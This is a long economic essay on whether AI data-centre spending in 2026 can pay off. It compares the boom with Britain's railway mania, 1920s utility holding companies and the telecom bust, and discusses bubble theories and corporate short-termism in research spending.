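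These studies mostly cover a period when AI models were much weaker than they are now, and companies often take years to reorganise around a new technology. The executives in the first survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Across the American economy, which produces about $31 trillion a year, that would be worth about $430 billion a year. By the earlier estimate, final customers worldwide have to pay about $330 billion a year to cover the equipment bought in 2026 alone. That gain could support one year's purchases, but not several years' purchases combined. The spending makes sense only if AI raises productivity much more than these executives expected.

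### Who keeps the gains?

AI use is growing much faster than spending on it. Bedrock, the AWS service that rents out models from many companies, handled nearly 17 times as many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) as a year earlier, while Fortune 500 companies' spending on it grew nearly sevenfold. If other customers' spending grew at the same rate, the average price per token fell by almost 60%. Peterson cites a similar pattern on the cloud platform Vercel, where OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled between June and July 2026 but its value at list prices rose only about 15%. Customers switching to cheaper models may explain part of the difference.

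Falling prices don't hurt a lab if its costs fall as fast. Its profit depends on the gap between price and cost, which depends on what else the customer could buy. Suppose a model does a task worth $100 to a company and costs the lab $10 to run. The company could instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, for $5.

| The company's alternative | Highest price the lab can charge | Lab's profit | Company's gain |
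| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $100 | $90 | $0 |
| An open-weight model whose work is worth $80 | $25 | $15 | $75 |
| An open-weight model whose work is worth $95 | $10 | $0 | $90 |

With the $80 alternative, the company can gain $75 without the lab, so it won't pay the lab more than $25. The lab's model creates $90 of value in every row, but the lab's profit disappears while its model is still slightly better than the free one.

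Vercel reported that open-weight models had reached 29% of the volume on its platform by July 2026. Its customers are mostly software developers, who can switch models more easily than a bank or a hospital can. Amazon's Andy Jassy expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95% of work within two to three years, with most customers using several. Amazon has a reason to hope so, because it earns money hosting whichever models customers choose, though it also owns a large stake in Anthropic.

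A lead in the best models is one of several things that still protect the labs' profits. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a rival six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long. When the leader reaches 27 hours, the rival is at about eight and a half. The leader can charge a high price for a 20-hour task that no other lab's model can do, while competition pushes down the price of a five-hour task. The leader has to keep improving its models, because its rival will be able to do the 20-hour task within months.

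A shortage of computing power also keeps prices up. An open-weight model is free to download, but somebody has to pay for the chips that run it, and a company with no spare chips gains little by cutting its prices to win customers. However, much of the profit from scarcity goes to suppliers. In July, Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan by $20 billion because memory and other components had become more expensive, so the extra money didn't buy extra capacity.

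Companies that already have the customers can take a share as well. Peterson reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which kept about 16% of those sales. The cloud companies can also sell their own models to the same customers.

But AI may take profit from a company's established business. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Growth in its search business had slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and investors feared that AI was drawing people away from search. Search advertising is unusually profitable, so Alphabet may earn less even if new AI revenue replaces it dollar for dollar.

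### Why sensible companies may build too much

The fear of losing an existing business can lead companies to build more than their industry can use. Suppose two cloud companies are each deciding whether to build a large data centre. The table shows profits and losses in billions of dollars, with the first company's result first.

| | Second company builds | Second company doesn't build |
| --- | --- | --- |
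| First company builds | −10, −10 | +40, −30 |
| First company doesn't build | −30, +40 | 0, 0 |

If the second company builds, the first loses 10 by building too and 30 by holding back. If the second doesn't build, the first gains 40 by building and nothing by holding back. Building is better in both cases, and the second company faces the same choice. So both build and both lose 10, though they would have broken even if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

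When only one company builds, the two together gain 10, because the other 30 of the builder's profit is business taken from its rival. In *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986), the economists Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed that this "business stealing" can draw too many companies into a market with high set-up costs, because each counts the customers it takes from others as a gain.

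A manager can reasonably defend an investment that loses 10 if staying out would have lost 30. The company's accounts will show only the loss of 10, because they don't record losses avoided. Its shareholders are better off than if it had stayed out, but worse off than if the race had never started.

The companies' own statements fit this account. Fitzgerald quotes Jassy calling AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and saying it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in". In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is using AI to improve AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Competitors can't easily agree to slow down together, since agreements to limit supply usually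 break competition law.

The example assumes that there isn't enough demand for two data centres. If there were, and each company made 15 when both built, building would still be the best choice and nobody would regret it. Real companies also build in stages, and can slow down when they see a rival has built too much. The race therefore doesn't prove that anyone is overbuilding, but the companies' eagerness to spend is weak evidence that the spending will pay off, because they might spend just as much if they expected to lose money.

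### Would AI that does research justify almost any spending?

Some people think ordinary revenue forecasts understate AI's potential value, because AI that can do research could speed up work on medicines, materials and energy, and design better versions of itself. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. Even a 20% chance that such AI raises output by 10% would mean an expected gain of $2.4 trillion a year, more than three times what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. On these numbers, the spending could be a good bet for the world even though it would probably fail to produce that gain.

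There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR published a study of this at Anthropic in November 2026, and Newsroom America reports that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stresses how uncertain this is. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The models' poor results on judgement also matter, because researchers have to choose which questions are worth pursuing.

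Investors would get only the part of the gain that AI companies keep as profit. If the companies keep 5% of the expected $2.4 trillion, they make $120 billion a year. That is less than the $139 billion a year that the 2026 purchases alone need to bring in for a 10% return, assuming servers last six years. If the companies keep 20%, they make $480 billion a year. Doubts about the profit share can therefore matter to an investor as much as doubts about the technology.

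The companies might keep a large share of the profit if one lab pulled far ahead. Suppose a lab leads by six months and its AI makes its research twice as fast as its rival's. After a year, the rival would need another 18 months at its own pace to reach the point the leader had reached. But if the rival has similar AI, its research speeds up too, and the lead doesn't grow. Several labs might then sell AI researchers at prices close to cost, which would be good for customers but bad for the labs' shareholders.

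Governments could also limit the labs' profits. They might restrict the most capable models, tax the labs heavily or stop them from selling to some customers. A lab that couldn't release its best model would still have to pay for the computing power it had reserved.

Finally, investors can be right about what AI will be able to do but wrong about when. Most servers bought in 2026 will be old or worn out by about 2032. If AI that can do research arrives in 2034, it will run on newer machines, which may belong to other companies. At a required return of 15% a year, $100 of profit is worth $66 today if it arrives in three years and $33 if it arrives in eight.

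An early breakthrough could hurt some investors too. AI that is good at research might find ways to do the same work with a tenth of the computing power. Unless customers then used at least ten times as much AI, the owners of existing data centres would have more capacity than anyone needed.

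## What do earlier technology booms show?

Companies have several times built more capacity for a new technology than anyone needed. TechCentral.ie reports that ECB economists compared AI with nineteenth-century railways, radio and electricity in the 1920s, and the dot-com boom. Britain's railways in the 1840s, American electric utilities in the 1920s, and telecommunications in the late 1990s are documented well enough to compare with AI. In all three cases the technology worked, but many investors lost money.

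### Britain's railway mania

Britain had about 2,100 miles of railway at the end of 1844 and about 6,100 miles six years later. Parliament, which had to authorise every line, approved much more, but companies never built roughly a third of what it approved. At the peak in 1847, railway construction took up about 7% of the country's GDP.

Investors paid for most of the construction by buying shares in instalments. A buyer might put down £5 for a £50 share, and the company would then demand the other £45 in "calls" as it built the line. If investors later valued the line at 10% more than its cost, a fully paid share would be worth £55, and a share with only the deposit paid would be worth £10, twice what the buyer had put down. If they valued it at 10% less, the part-paid share would be worth nothing and its owner would still owe £45.

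Railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845, then lost about two thirds of their value by 1850. Construction peaked two years after share prices did, because companies had already started their lines and shareholders were legally bound to pay further instalments on their shares when the companies called for them. Some had to sell other shares to raise the money, which pushed prices down further. The losers were mostly shareholders, including merchants, clergymen, Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. George Hudson, the most powerful railway chairman of the time, fell from power in 1849 after shareholders found that his companies had paid dividends out of capital.

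Historians disagree about how foolish these investors were. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies technology manias, argues in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010) that they had reliable figures and ignored them. Promoters forecast a line's traffic by counting travellers on nearby roads and multiplying the result, since the first railways had greatly increased travel. This worked while railways competed with stagecoaches, but by 1845 many of the proposed lines would have taken passengers from other railways. Newspapers regularly printed the railways' revenue, so anyone could have compared it with what all the new lines needed to earn and seen that total revenue would have to grow much faster than it ever had.

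Gareth Campbell and John Turner judge the investors less harshly. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (2012), they found that experienced, wealthy people had supplied much of the money. Campbell also found, in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012), that share prices predicted dividends fairly well for the next few years but not the long decline that followed. Both accounts could be right, since investors may have judged each company's near future sensibly without checking whether the country could support all the lines at once. A similar mistake about the long term would matter even more for AI labs, because in Peterson's main case for Anthropic, about three quarters of the value comes from cash generated more than ten years from now.

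Most of the railway lines stayed in use, and many still carry trains. But Britain paid for many duplicate routes. The economic historian Mark Casson estimated in *The World's First Railway System* (2009) that a well-planned network of about 13,000 miles could have done the work of the 20,000 miles that existed by 1914.

### American electric utilities in the 1920s

About 35% of American homes had electricity in 1920, and 68% did in 1930. Utilities connected them by spending a little under 1% of GDP a year on power stations and lines. Relative to the economy, this boom was much smaller than the railway boom, but its financing was more fragile.

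Local utilities sold bonds to pay for their equipment. Holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies, then borrowed to buy the utilities' ordinary shares. Other holding companies borrowed to buy shares in those holding companies, and some groups had several such layers.

Suppose a utility has a plant that costs $100 million and earns $6 million a year before interest. At every level, lenders provide 60% of the money at 5% interest, and the company above owns all the ordinary shares.

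| Company | Money from shareholders | Profit in a normal year | Profit if the plant earns 20% less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local utility | $40 million | $3 million | $1.8 million |
| First holding company | $16 million | $1.8 million | $0.6 million |
| Second holding company | $6.4 million | $1.32 million | $0.12 million |

Shareholders in the second holding company control a $100 million plant with only $6.4 million, and in a normal year they earn more than 20% on their money. But a 20% fall in the plant's earnings cuts their profit by 91%. If the plant's earnings fall slightly further, the second holding company can no longer pay its interest, even though the plant is still profitable.

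By 1932, eight holding companies controlled almost three quarters of the privately owned electricity business. Utility shares fell nearly 90% between 1929 and 1932, and Middle West Utilities, the centre of Samuel Insull's Chicago empire, collapsed in April 1932. More than 50 holding companies went bankrupt between 1929 and 1936. Many of the people who lost money were the utilities' own customers, because employees had sold them shares door to door.

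Utilities generated about 14% less electricity in 1932 than in 1929, but by 1935 they had passed the 1929 level. The Great Depression ruined companies of every kind, so the way utilities borrowed doesn't explain the whole collapse. But share prices fell 90% while output fell only 14%, which shows how much damage borrowing in layers can do even when demand holds up fairly well. Congress responded in 1935 with a law that forced most of the large holding companies to break up.

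### Telecoms and the hundred-day myth

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the boom to 1997 and the bust to 2000, and argues that both make sense only in light of changes in technology and regulation. A 1996 law let American telephone companies enter one another's markets. New equipment let a single optical fibre carry many signals at once, each in a different colour of light. Nobody had much experience with either change, and forecasts for the industry were badly wrong.

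The most famous false claim was that internet traffic doubled every hundred days. The telecommunications company WorldCom promoted it, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in 1998. It had been roughly true for a short time in 1995 and 1996, when the internet was small. Coffman and Odlyzko showed in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) that growth had since slowed, with traffic doubling about once a year.

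In three years, traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold, while traffic that doubles every hundred days grows almost 2,000-fold. A company that believed the myth would therefore have thought even a huge network too small. The claim was hard to check because the government had closed its own internet backbone in 1995, and the private companies whose networks replaced it didn't have to publish their traffic.

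Rival companies also laid fibre along the same routes. Gerena describes a consultant in Washington, D.C., who in the late 1990s couldn't drive down a major street without coming across at least one trench, because each company was laying fibre next to what another had laid the month before. The mayor eventually suspended the digging.

Investment by American telecommunications companies peaked at about 1.2% of GDP in 2000. They borrowed much of the money through bonds, bank loans and loans from their equipment suppliers. Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, had promised its customers about $8.1 billion in financing, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. It agreed to lend up to $2 billion to a single customer, Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to offices. When Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, Lucent lost a customer and money it had lent. Lucent's shares fell by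 about 99% between late 1999 and 2002.

The telecom industry ran up more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide, its shares lost $4 trillion in value and its capital investment fell by half, according to Noam (2006). The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002. The damage spread to other kinds of technology. American business spending on computers, communications equipment and software fell almost 17% in 2001, but by 2003 it was growing again at about 21% a year after inflation. Noam thinks the telecom industry may keep going through booms and busts, because it stabilised in 2004 without removing their causes.

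The fibre took much longer to fill. By common estimates, companies were using less than 5% of it in the early 2000s. Some spare fibre made sense, since digging a trench costs far more than putting extra strands in it. If companies use 5% of the fibre and traffic doubles every year, filling the rest takes a little over four years. If better equipment also lets each strand carry ten times as much, it takes more than seven and a half years. With that equipment and traffic growing 50% a year, closer to the pace of the later 2000s, it would take about 13 years.

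Much of the fibre was still unused in the late 2000s. Other companies could buy or rent it cheaply, and Google bought some. Telecom investors had therefore paid, at a loss, for some of the cheap capacity that helped today's hyperscalers grow.

### How AI compares

The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, or 2.4% of American GDP. That figure overstates AI's share of the American economy because the companies also build abroad and buy things unrelated to AI, but it leaves out Oracle, CoreWeave and other builders.

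| | British railways, 1840s | American utilities, 1920s | American telecoms, 1996–2002 | AI, up to December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What companies built | About 4,000 miles of railway | Power stations and lines | Fibre networks | Data centres full of chips |
| Yearly investment, as a share of GDP | About 7% at the peak | A little under 1% | About 1.2% at the peak | About 2.4%, and rising |
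| Where the money came from | Shares bought in instalments | Bonds and layers of holding companies | Bonds, bank loans and supplier credit | Profits at first, now more debt and supplier credit |
| Fall in share prices | About two thirds | Nearly 90% | 78% (Nasdaq) | About 12% (Nasdaq) |
| Who lost | Shareholders | Holding companies' shareholders and lenders | Shareholders, lenders and equipment makers | Mostly recent buyers of shares, so far |
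| What remained in use | Most of the lines | Nearly all the power stations | The fibre, after years of waiting | Unknown |

The Federal Reserve's November 2026 report was more cautious than this table. According to 樊's summary, the Fed's view is that AI investment may soon outpace the telecom cycle of the 1990s. Part of the difference probably comes from what each comparison counts. For example, the telecom figure in the table leaves out the computers and software that other companies bought during the dot-com boom.

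AI spending could come closer to the scale of the railways. Croucher reports that the ECB cites forecasts that the largest American technology companies will make about $5.5 trillion in total capital investments by 2030. Spread evenly over 2026 to 2030, that would be $1.1 trillion a year, or about 3.5% of America's current GDP. The ECB warns that a debt-funded boom can end in overbuilding and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy, but acknowledges that the hyperscalers' earnings have so far broadly kept up with expectations.

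#### What is similar

Supplier credit is one of the closest parallels between the AI and telecom booms. Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI equals about 23% of its annual sales at the latest rate, almost the same proportion as Lucent's commitments to its customers. However, if its profits hold up, Nvidia could cover the whole guarantee with about half a year's profit, while Lucent was already short of cash when its customers began to fail.

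Funding for AI investment has also shifted recently from profits to debt. Roland (2025), in *US Fed Gov. Jefferson says AI stock swings pose less threat*, quotes Philip Jefferson of the Federal Reserve, who said that AI share trading was more concentrated "among established firms with actual earnings" than trading in the dot-com era. When Jefferson compared AI with the late 1990s in his speech (Federal Reserve, 2025), the hyperscalers could still pay for most of their data centres themselves. A year later, the Fed still credited their strong cash flow with limiting their borrowing, but only until 2026. The ECB now sees the rapid shift to debt as a parallel with the dot-com bubble.

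AI companies have also made commitments that could keep them building after investors lose interest. Railway shareholders had to keep paying instalments on their shares for years after prices fell, and the leases and contracts that hyperscalers have signed, worth trillions of dollars, work in a similar way. Construction would probably continue for some time after a crash in AI shares, adding capacity just when customers were spending less.

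Anthropic's accounts show that its revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, doubling about every hundred days, the same rate WorldCom claimed for internet traffic. Customers paid that money, so this is much better evidence than WorldCom had. But fast growth from a small base often slows, as it did for internet traffic after 1996. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue grew at a pace that would double it in about five and a half months. A company that ordered chips on the assumption that revenue would keep doubling every hundred days would already have ordered too many.

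#### What is different

The main builders of AI data centres are very profitable, while many telecom companies of the 1990s had few customers and large debts. This is the strongest reason to expect fewer bankruptcies this time, but a weaker reason to expect good returns on the data centres, because profitable companies can waste money. For example, Britain's leading railways were paying dividends of around 10% in the mid-1840s. They built new lines partly to keep rivals out of their territory, and their dividends fell along with other railways'.

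Customers are also using the capacity that exists. Most fibre lay unused in 2001, whereas in the autumn of 2026 cloud companies were still describing shortages and even old AI chips were fully booked. But Britain's railways were busy in 1845 too, and their success was the reason investors wanted more of them. Full data centres today show that companies didn't build too many two years ago, but they are much weaker evidence that the ones opening in 2028 will be needed.

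The last big difference, which counts against AI, is that chips lose value every year, while a railway or fibre cable can stay useful until customers arrive. If demand fell short and took six years to recover, the servers bought in 2026 would be worth nothing and the buildings about $179 billion, on the earlier assumptions about how long each asset lasts. That is about a quarter of the original $730 billion. Anyone who bought the data centres after a crash would get useful buildings and grid connections but would have to buy new chips.

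Slok (2026) argues that the present AI boom depends less on money that can disappear in a downturn, because pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds provide much more of the funding. That makes sudden forced sales less likely, but lenders benefit less from being able to wait when most of the money has been spent on equipment that loses value in the meantime.

### Is there a usual order of events?

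The economist Carlota Perez gives the best-known general account of technology booms in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She identifies five technological revolutions since the 1770s and argues that each has gone through the same sequence of stages.

In the installation period, which lasts 20 to 30 years, financiers invest heavily in the new technology and compete to build its infrastructure. Near the end, share prices stop reflecting profits. A crash follows, often with a recession and a struggle over new rules. In the deployment period, companies in every industry learn to use the infrastructure the speculators paid for, and growth is slower but benefits more people. The railway mania and the dot-com boom both fit this pattern well, since the new networks changed ordinary business over a long period after each one.

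On this account, a bubble is painful but useful. Careful investors would never have paid for so much track or fibre so early, because much of the value went to other people. The account also offers some comfort to people who believe in AI but fear a crash, because it places the most widespread benefits after the crash.

AI doesn't fit the theory well, though. In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), Perez treats AI as part of the information revolution that began with the microprocessor in 1971, rather than as a new revolution. That revolution already had its installation period and its crash, in 2000, so AI should be arriving in the calmer deployment period. Yet investment in AI is bigger than anything before the crash. Calling AI a sixth revolution that is still being installed would resolve the conflict, but if the theory can be adjusted that way, it can fit almost any boom.

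The utilities don't fit Perez's theory neatly either. She places electricity in a revolution that started in the 1870s and reached its turning point in the 1890s, so the utility boom of the 1920s came decades after speculation should have peaked. She assigns the crash of 1929 to a different revolution, that of cars and mass production. Because the theory draws on only five revolutions, it is more useful for explaining why a crash need not end a technology than for predicting when a crash will come.

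Its good outcome also depends on cheap infrastructure outlasting the crash. If AI investment collapsed, most of the chips would be obsolete before a long deployment period was over. Trained models, better software and skilled people would remain, and they may matter more than the hardware. But models also age quickly, so what remained would be less durable than a railway.

### Four conditions for a technology bubble

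Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, of the University of Maryland, compared 88 technologies from the past 150 years in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), including many that never had a bubble. They found that four conditions made a bubble in share prices more likely.

Goldfarb and Kirsch's first condition is uncertainty. Investors may not know whether a technology will work, who will pay for it or which companies will keep the profit, so optimists can push prices a long way before anyone proves them wrong. The second condition is that the public can invest in "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend mainly on that technology. In the 1920s, for example, people who believed in radio could buy shares in the Radio Corporation of America. The third is a supply of novice investors, who have less experience of judging such companies. The fourth is a story that is easy to repeat and makes the technology's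 success seem inevitable.

In October 2025, the journalist Brian Merchant asked Goldfarb to rate AI on the pair's scale from 0 to 8, and Goldfarb gave it an 8. A year has passed since then, so each of the four conditions is worth checking separately.

Uncertainty about AI is still very high. Few people now doubt that the technology works or that companies will pay for it, but people disagree about how much customers will eventually spend and whether the labs can charge well above their costs. Those two questions matter most to shareholders.

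Pure plays were fairly scarce when Goldfarb gave that score. Nvidia and CoreWeave were listed, but investors could bet on a leading lab only indirectly, by buying shares in Microsoft, Amazon or Alphabet. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 let them invest in one directly. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reports the ECB's warning that a wave of large share offerings could be a sign of the excitement that comes late in a boom.

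The evidence on novice investors is more mixed. Ordinary people can buy AI shares on their phones, and many own them through pension funds without having chosen to. But hyperscalers, suppliers and professional funds provide most of the money for data centres. Novice investors may also be an unreliable sign of a bubble, because Campbell and Turner found that experienced investors did much to feed the railway mania.

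The story about AI is unusually compelling, since AI might do the work of scientists and help to build its own successors. Some of the story is true, and outside testers can check parts of it, whereas nobody could check claims about internet traffic in 1998. But even a true story about what models can do may lead people to pay too much for the companies that make them. In 1845, people paid too much for railway companies because they believed, correctly, that railways would transform Britain.

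AI therefore clearly meets two of the conditions, uncertainty and a good story. It has come much closer to meeting the pure-play condition in the past year, and it partly meets the one on novices. That makes a price bubble more likely than for most technologies, but it can't show how much of the current price is a bubble, because none of the four conditions compares prices with profits. Researchers also already know how an old technology turned out when they judge how uncertain or exciting it was, which may bias their scores.

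The four conditions are also a poor guide to a credit bubble. By the 1920s electricity was a proven product, sold mostly by local monopolies at regulated prices. There was little uncertainty about demand, but the holding companies still failed because they owed too much. An AI company with an excellent product and plenty of customers could fail for the same reason.

### Which booms do people remember?

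Comparing AI with railways, electricity and the internet builds in assumptions about how the boom will end. All three changed the world, so the comparison assumes that AI will also leave something valuable behind. They also had famous crashes, which makes a crash look inevitable. Statement's *Is the AI Boom Heading for a Dotcom-Style Bust?* reports the BIS view that in such episodes a real breakthrough attracts more money than its returns can justify, and investment then falls sharply. The pattern is consistent partly because economists looking for precedents pick booms that ended this way.

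Some booms went well for investors, including Britain's railway mania of the 1830s, which contemporaries mocked as reckless. Odlyzko calls it a "successful investment mania" in the subtitle of *This Time Is Different* (2010), because shareholders who held on earned good returns once the lines opened. That success made it easier to ignore critics of the 1840s mania, and an investor in 1845 who relied on the most recent precedent would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

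Other booms, rarely mentioned in discussions of AI, left almost nothing behind. Daniel Klein and John Majewski's *Plank Road Fever in Antebellum America* (1994) describes one of them. In the late 1840s and early 1850s, Americans built about 10,000 miles of plank roads, which were toll roads surfaced with wooden boards. Farmers wanted a smoother route to market, and a plank road was much cheaper than a railway. Promoters said the boards would last eight to twelve years, but many wore out in four or five. Tolls couldn't pay for new boards that often, and companies soon abandoned most of the roads.

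## Do quarterly expectations shorten research?

Listed American companies report their profits every three months, and analysts publish forecasts beforehand. If a research project takes eight years to pay off, the company will report its profits about 32 times before anyone knows whether the project was worth the money. Critics of the stock market say that companies abandon many good projects before then. They call this short-termism, which means giving up projects worth more in the long run to improve results sooner.

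Many economists used to dismiss the claim that quarterly expectations shorten research. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that even the shortest-term traders can gain from a long-term investment, because the next buyer will pay for the expected profits. A manager who cut valuable research would therefore only push the share price down. The economist Michael Jensen concluded in 1986 that short-sighted managers must care too little about their share price, or misunderstand it.

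### Why managers cut research when nobody is fooled

Stein (1989) showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* that managers who care about the share price can cut good projects even when investors are perfectly rational. This can happen whenever investors can't see everything the managers do.

Suppose a company would earn $100 million a year if it took on every worthwhile project. Its profit varies, partly for lasting reasons, such as a better product, and partly for temporary ones, such as a mild winter. Investors see only the total profit and use it to estimate future profit.

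The manager now drops $10 million of small research projects that investors can't see. Profit rises by $10 million this year, but the projects would have added $12 million to next year's profit. In effect, the company has borrowed $10 million at 20% interest. If investors require a 9% return and expect the extra $10 million every year, they will add $111 million to the company's value. A manager who is about to sell some shares therefore has a reason to make the cut.

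Rational investors know this, so they expect the cut. Each year the manager drops $10 million of research, and the company loses $12 million because of the previous year's cut, so it reports a profit of $98 million. Investors add back the $2 million and conclude that the underlying profit is $100 million. They value the company correctly, but it earns $2 million a year less than it would without the cuts.

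If the manager stops cutting, this year's reported profit falls to $88 million. Investors can't see that the research has resumed, so they add back the usual $2 million and conclude that the underlying profit has dropped to $90 million. If they think half of that drop will last, they value the company about $56 million lower, while the benefit of the research arrives only next year. So the manager keeps cutting. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, which is also the kind of problem that can lead two cloud companies to build too much. Everyone would be better off with no cuts and no suspicion, but if investors stopped suspecting cuts, the manager could gain by making them again.

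The model also gives the point at which the manager stops cutting:

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

Here b is the amount the manager cuts, and c′(b) is what cutting one more dollar costs the company next year. Investors require a return of r, π is the fraction of the manager's shares that will be sold soon, and α is the part of a profit surprise that investors expect to last. If π is zero, the right-hand side is 1 + r, and the manager drops only projects that return less than investors require. The table shows the lowest return at which the manager keeps a hidden project when r is 9%.

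| Shares the manager will sell soon | Investors expect 20% of a surprise to last | Investors expect 50% to last | Investors expect 80% to last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2% | 16% | 24% | 31% |
| 5% | 27% | 47% | 66% |
| 10% | 48% | 88% | 129% |

These figures wouldn't apply exactly to a real company, because the model assumes every project pays off after exactly one year. But they show that a little concern for today's price can rule out many good projects. The selling also doesn't have to be voluntary. Stein notes that π could stand for the chance of a hostile takeover, or for the company's need to raise money by issuing shares.

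Stein's examples of hidden investment are customer service and temporarily low prices. Research fits the model less neatly because companies publish their total research and development (R&D) spending, but investors who see a lower total still can't tell whether the company dropped a hopeless project or its best one. Investors can see factories and equipment most easily, so Stein expects managers to cut them last.

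Jensen's evidence against short-termism included a finding that share prices usually rise when companies announce more capital spending. In Stein's model, prices should rise on such announcements if managers are too cautious, because a company that rejects everything returning less than 24% will announce only unusually good projects.

### Why research is easier to cut than servers

Accounting rules give managers another reason to cut research first. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) explains that American companies generally have to subtract research spending from profit immediately, while they subtract the cost of equipment gradually, through depreciation.

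| | $6 billion of research | $6 billion of six-year servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash spent in the first year | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Reduction in first-year profit | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| Reduction in profit in each of the next five years | None | $1 billion |

The difference is even larger over a single quarter. A company that needs another $100 million of profit this quarter can cut $100 million of research. To get the same result from servers, it would have to cancel $2.4 billion of purchases planned for the first day of the quarter, because a server depreciated over six years adds only a twenty-fourth of its cost to expenses in three months. Cancelling servers in the last week would barely raise that quarter's profit. Quarterly profit targets therefore give companies a much stronger reason to cut research than to cut spending on data centres.

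Depreciation on the equipment bought in 2026 will reduce the hyperscalers' profits for years afterward. Managers can't cut that charge, so if revenue disappoints in 2028, they could cut research instead.

This asymmetry has exceptions. Companies that follow international accounting rules, as most European ones do, spread some late-stage development costs over several years. A lab that owns the chips it uses for research also spreads their cost, while one that rents computing power subtracts the rent from profit at once. And spending $6 billion lowers free cash flow by $6 billion, whether the money goes to research or servers. If investors pay more attention to cash now that several hyperscalers are running short of it, data centres will lose some of their advantage over research.

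A company can also fund research without subtracting the cost from its profit by buying a stake in another company that does it. Stein describes how Analog Devices, a chipmaker, put more than $28 million into young technology firms by 1984. Analog's profits did not include those firms' losses until an accounting change in 1985. Its yearly investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research budget kept growing. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one company and 1985 was a bad year for chipmakers. But the same incentive exists today. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added to its profit in 2026, while the same kind of research inside Amazon would have reduced it. The accounting treatment depends on the type of stake. Microsoft, for example, has had to deduct a share of OpenAI's losses.

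### What executives admit and what companies do

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked American financial executives what they would do if their company looked likely to miss a profit target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as R&D, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even at a small cost in value. Only 8% would change an accounting assumption, such as the expected return on the pension fund. They may have been reluctant to change the accounts because the survey took place soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

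The executives surveyed also estimated the probability that their company would take on a hypothetical project that returns 16% a year when investors require 12%. The project would lower that quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and analysts expect $1.90.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average probability of going ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
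| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally good in every row, so the drop from 80% to 59% is due to the prospect of missing the forecast. In the last row, the company will miss by 50 cents anyway and has little reason to protect another 10 cents, yet executives were least willing to take the project. Graham and colleagues had expected the opposite. The reason may be that executives become more cautious about spending when profits are poor.

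Private companies, which have no share price to protect, answered much like listed ones. About 86% said they would cut discretionary spending, and they put the chance of going ahead with the project at 63% if it meant missing the target. Only 46 of the roughly 400 companies were private, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that lenders, owners and bonus plans can create the same pressure as the stock market. Also, only about a tenth of the executives contacted replied to the survey, and people don't always do what they say they would.

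Terry studied the behavior of about 1,500 listed firms between 1990 and 2018. Far more of them reported profits just above the analysts' forecast than just below it, which suggests that some managers were adjusting something to meet it. R&D grew 4.4 percentage points less at companies that just met the forecast than at those that just missed. Patent growth at the companies that just met it was 23% lower over the next four years. Their capital spending also grew 2 percentage points less, but that gap was too small to distinguish from chance. One would expect this pattern from the accounting rules.

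Managers had good reason to worry about missing the forecast. Chief executives and finance chiefs at companies that just met it earned 3.6% more and were less likely to leave during the following year.

The companies that just meet a forecast include those that cut research in order to do so, so Terry doesn't claim that meeting a forecast causes research to fall. The comparison detects the behaviour but doesn't measure how much it harms the economy. To estimate that, Terry built a model in which managers like research too much, perhaps because it brings them prestige. Boards in the model use profit targets to restrain them, which raises the average company's value by about 1%.

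In this model, a research project can be a poor investment for a firm's shareholders but good for society, because other companies learn from the research without paying for it. Profit targets stop some of these projects, which lowers economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. After five years, the American economy would be about 0.25% smaller than it would have been without the targets, or roughly $78 billion a year at its present size. That loss is real, but far too small to call a crisis. The estimate depends on the assumption that managers left alone would do too much research.

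### What happens after a company lists its shares?

Comparing companies before and after they go public can be misleading. Many go public just after a breakthrough, so their next inventions would probably look worse even if they had stayed private.

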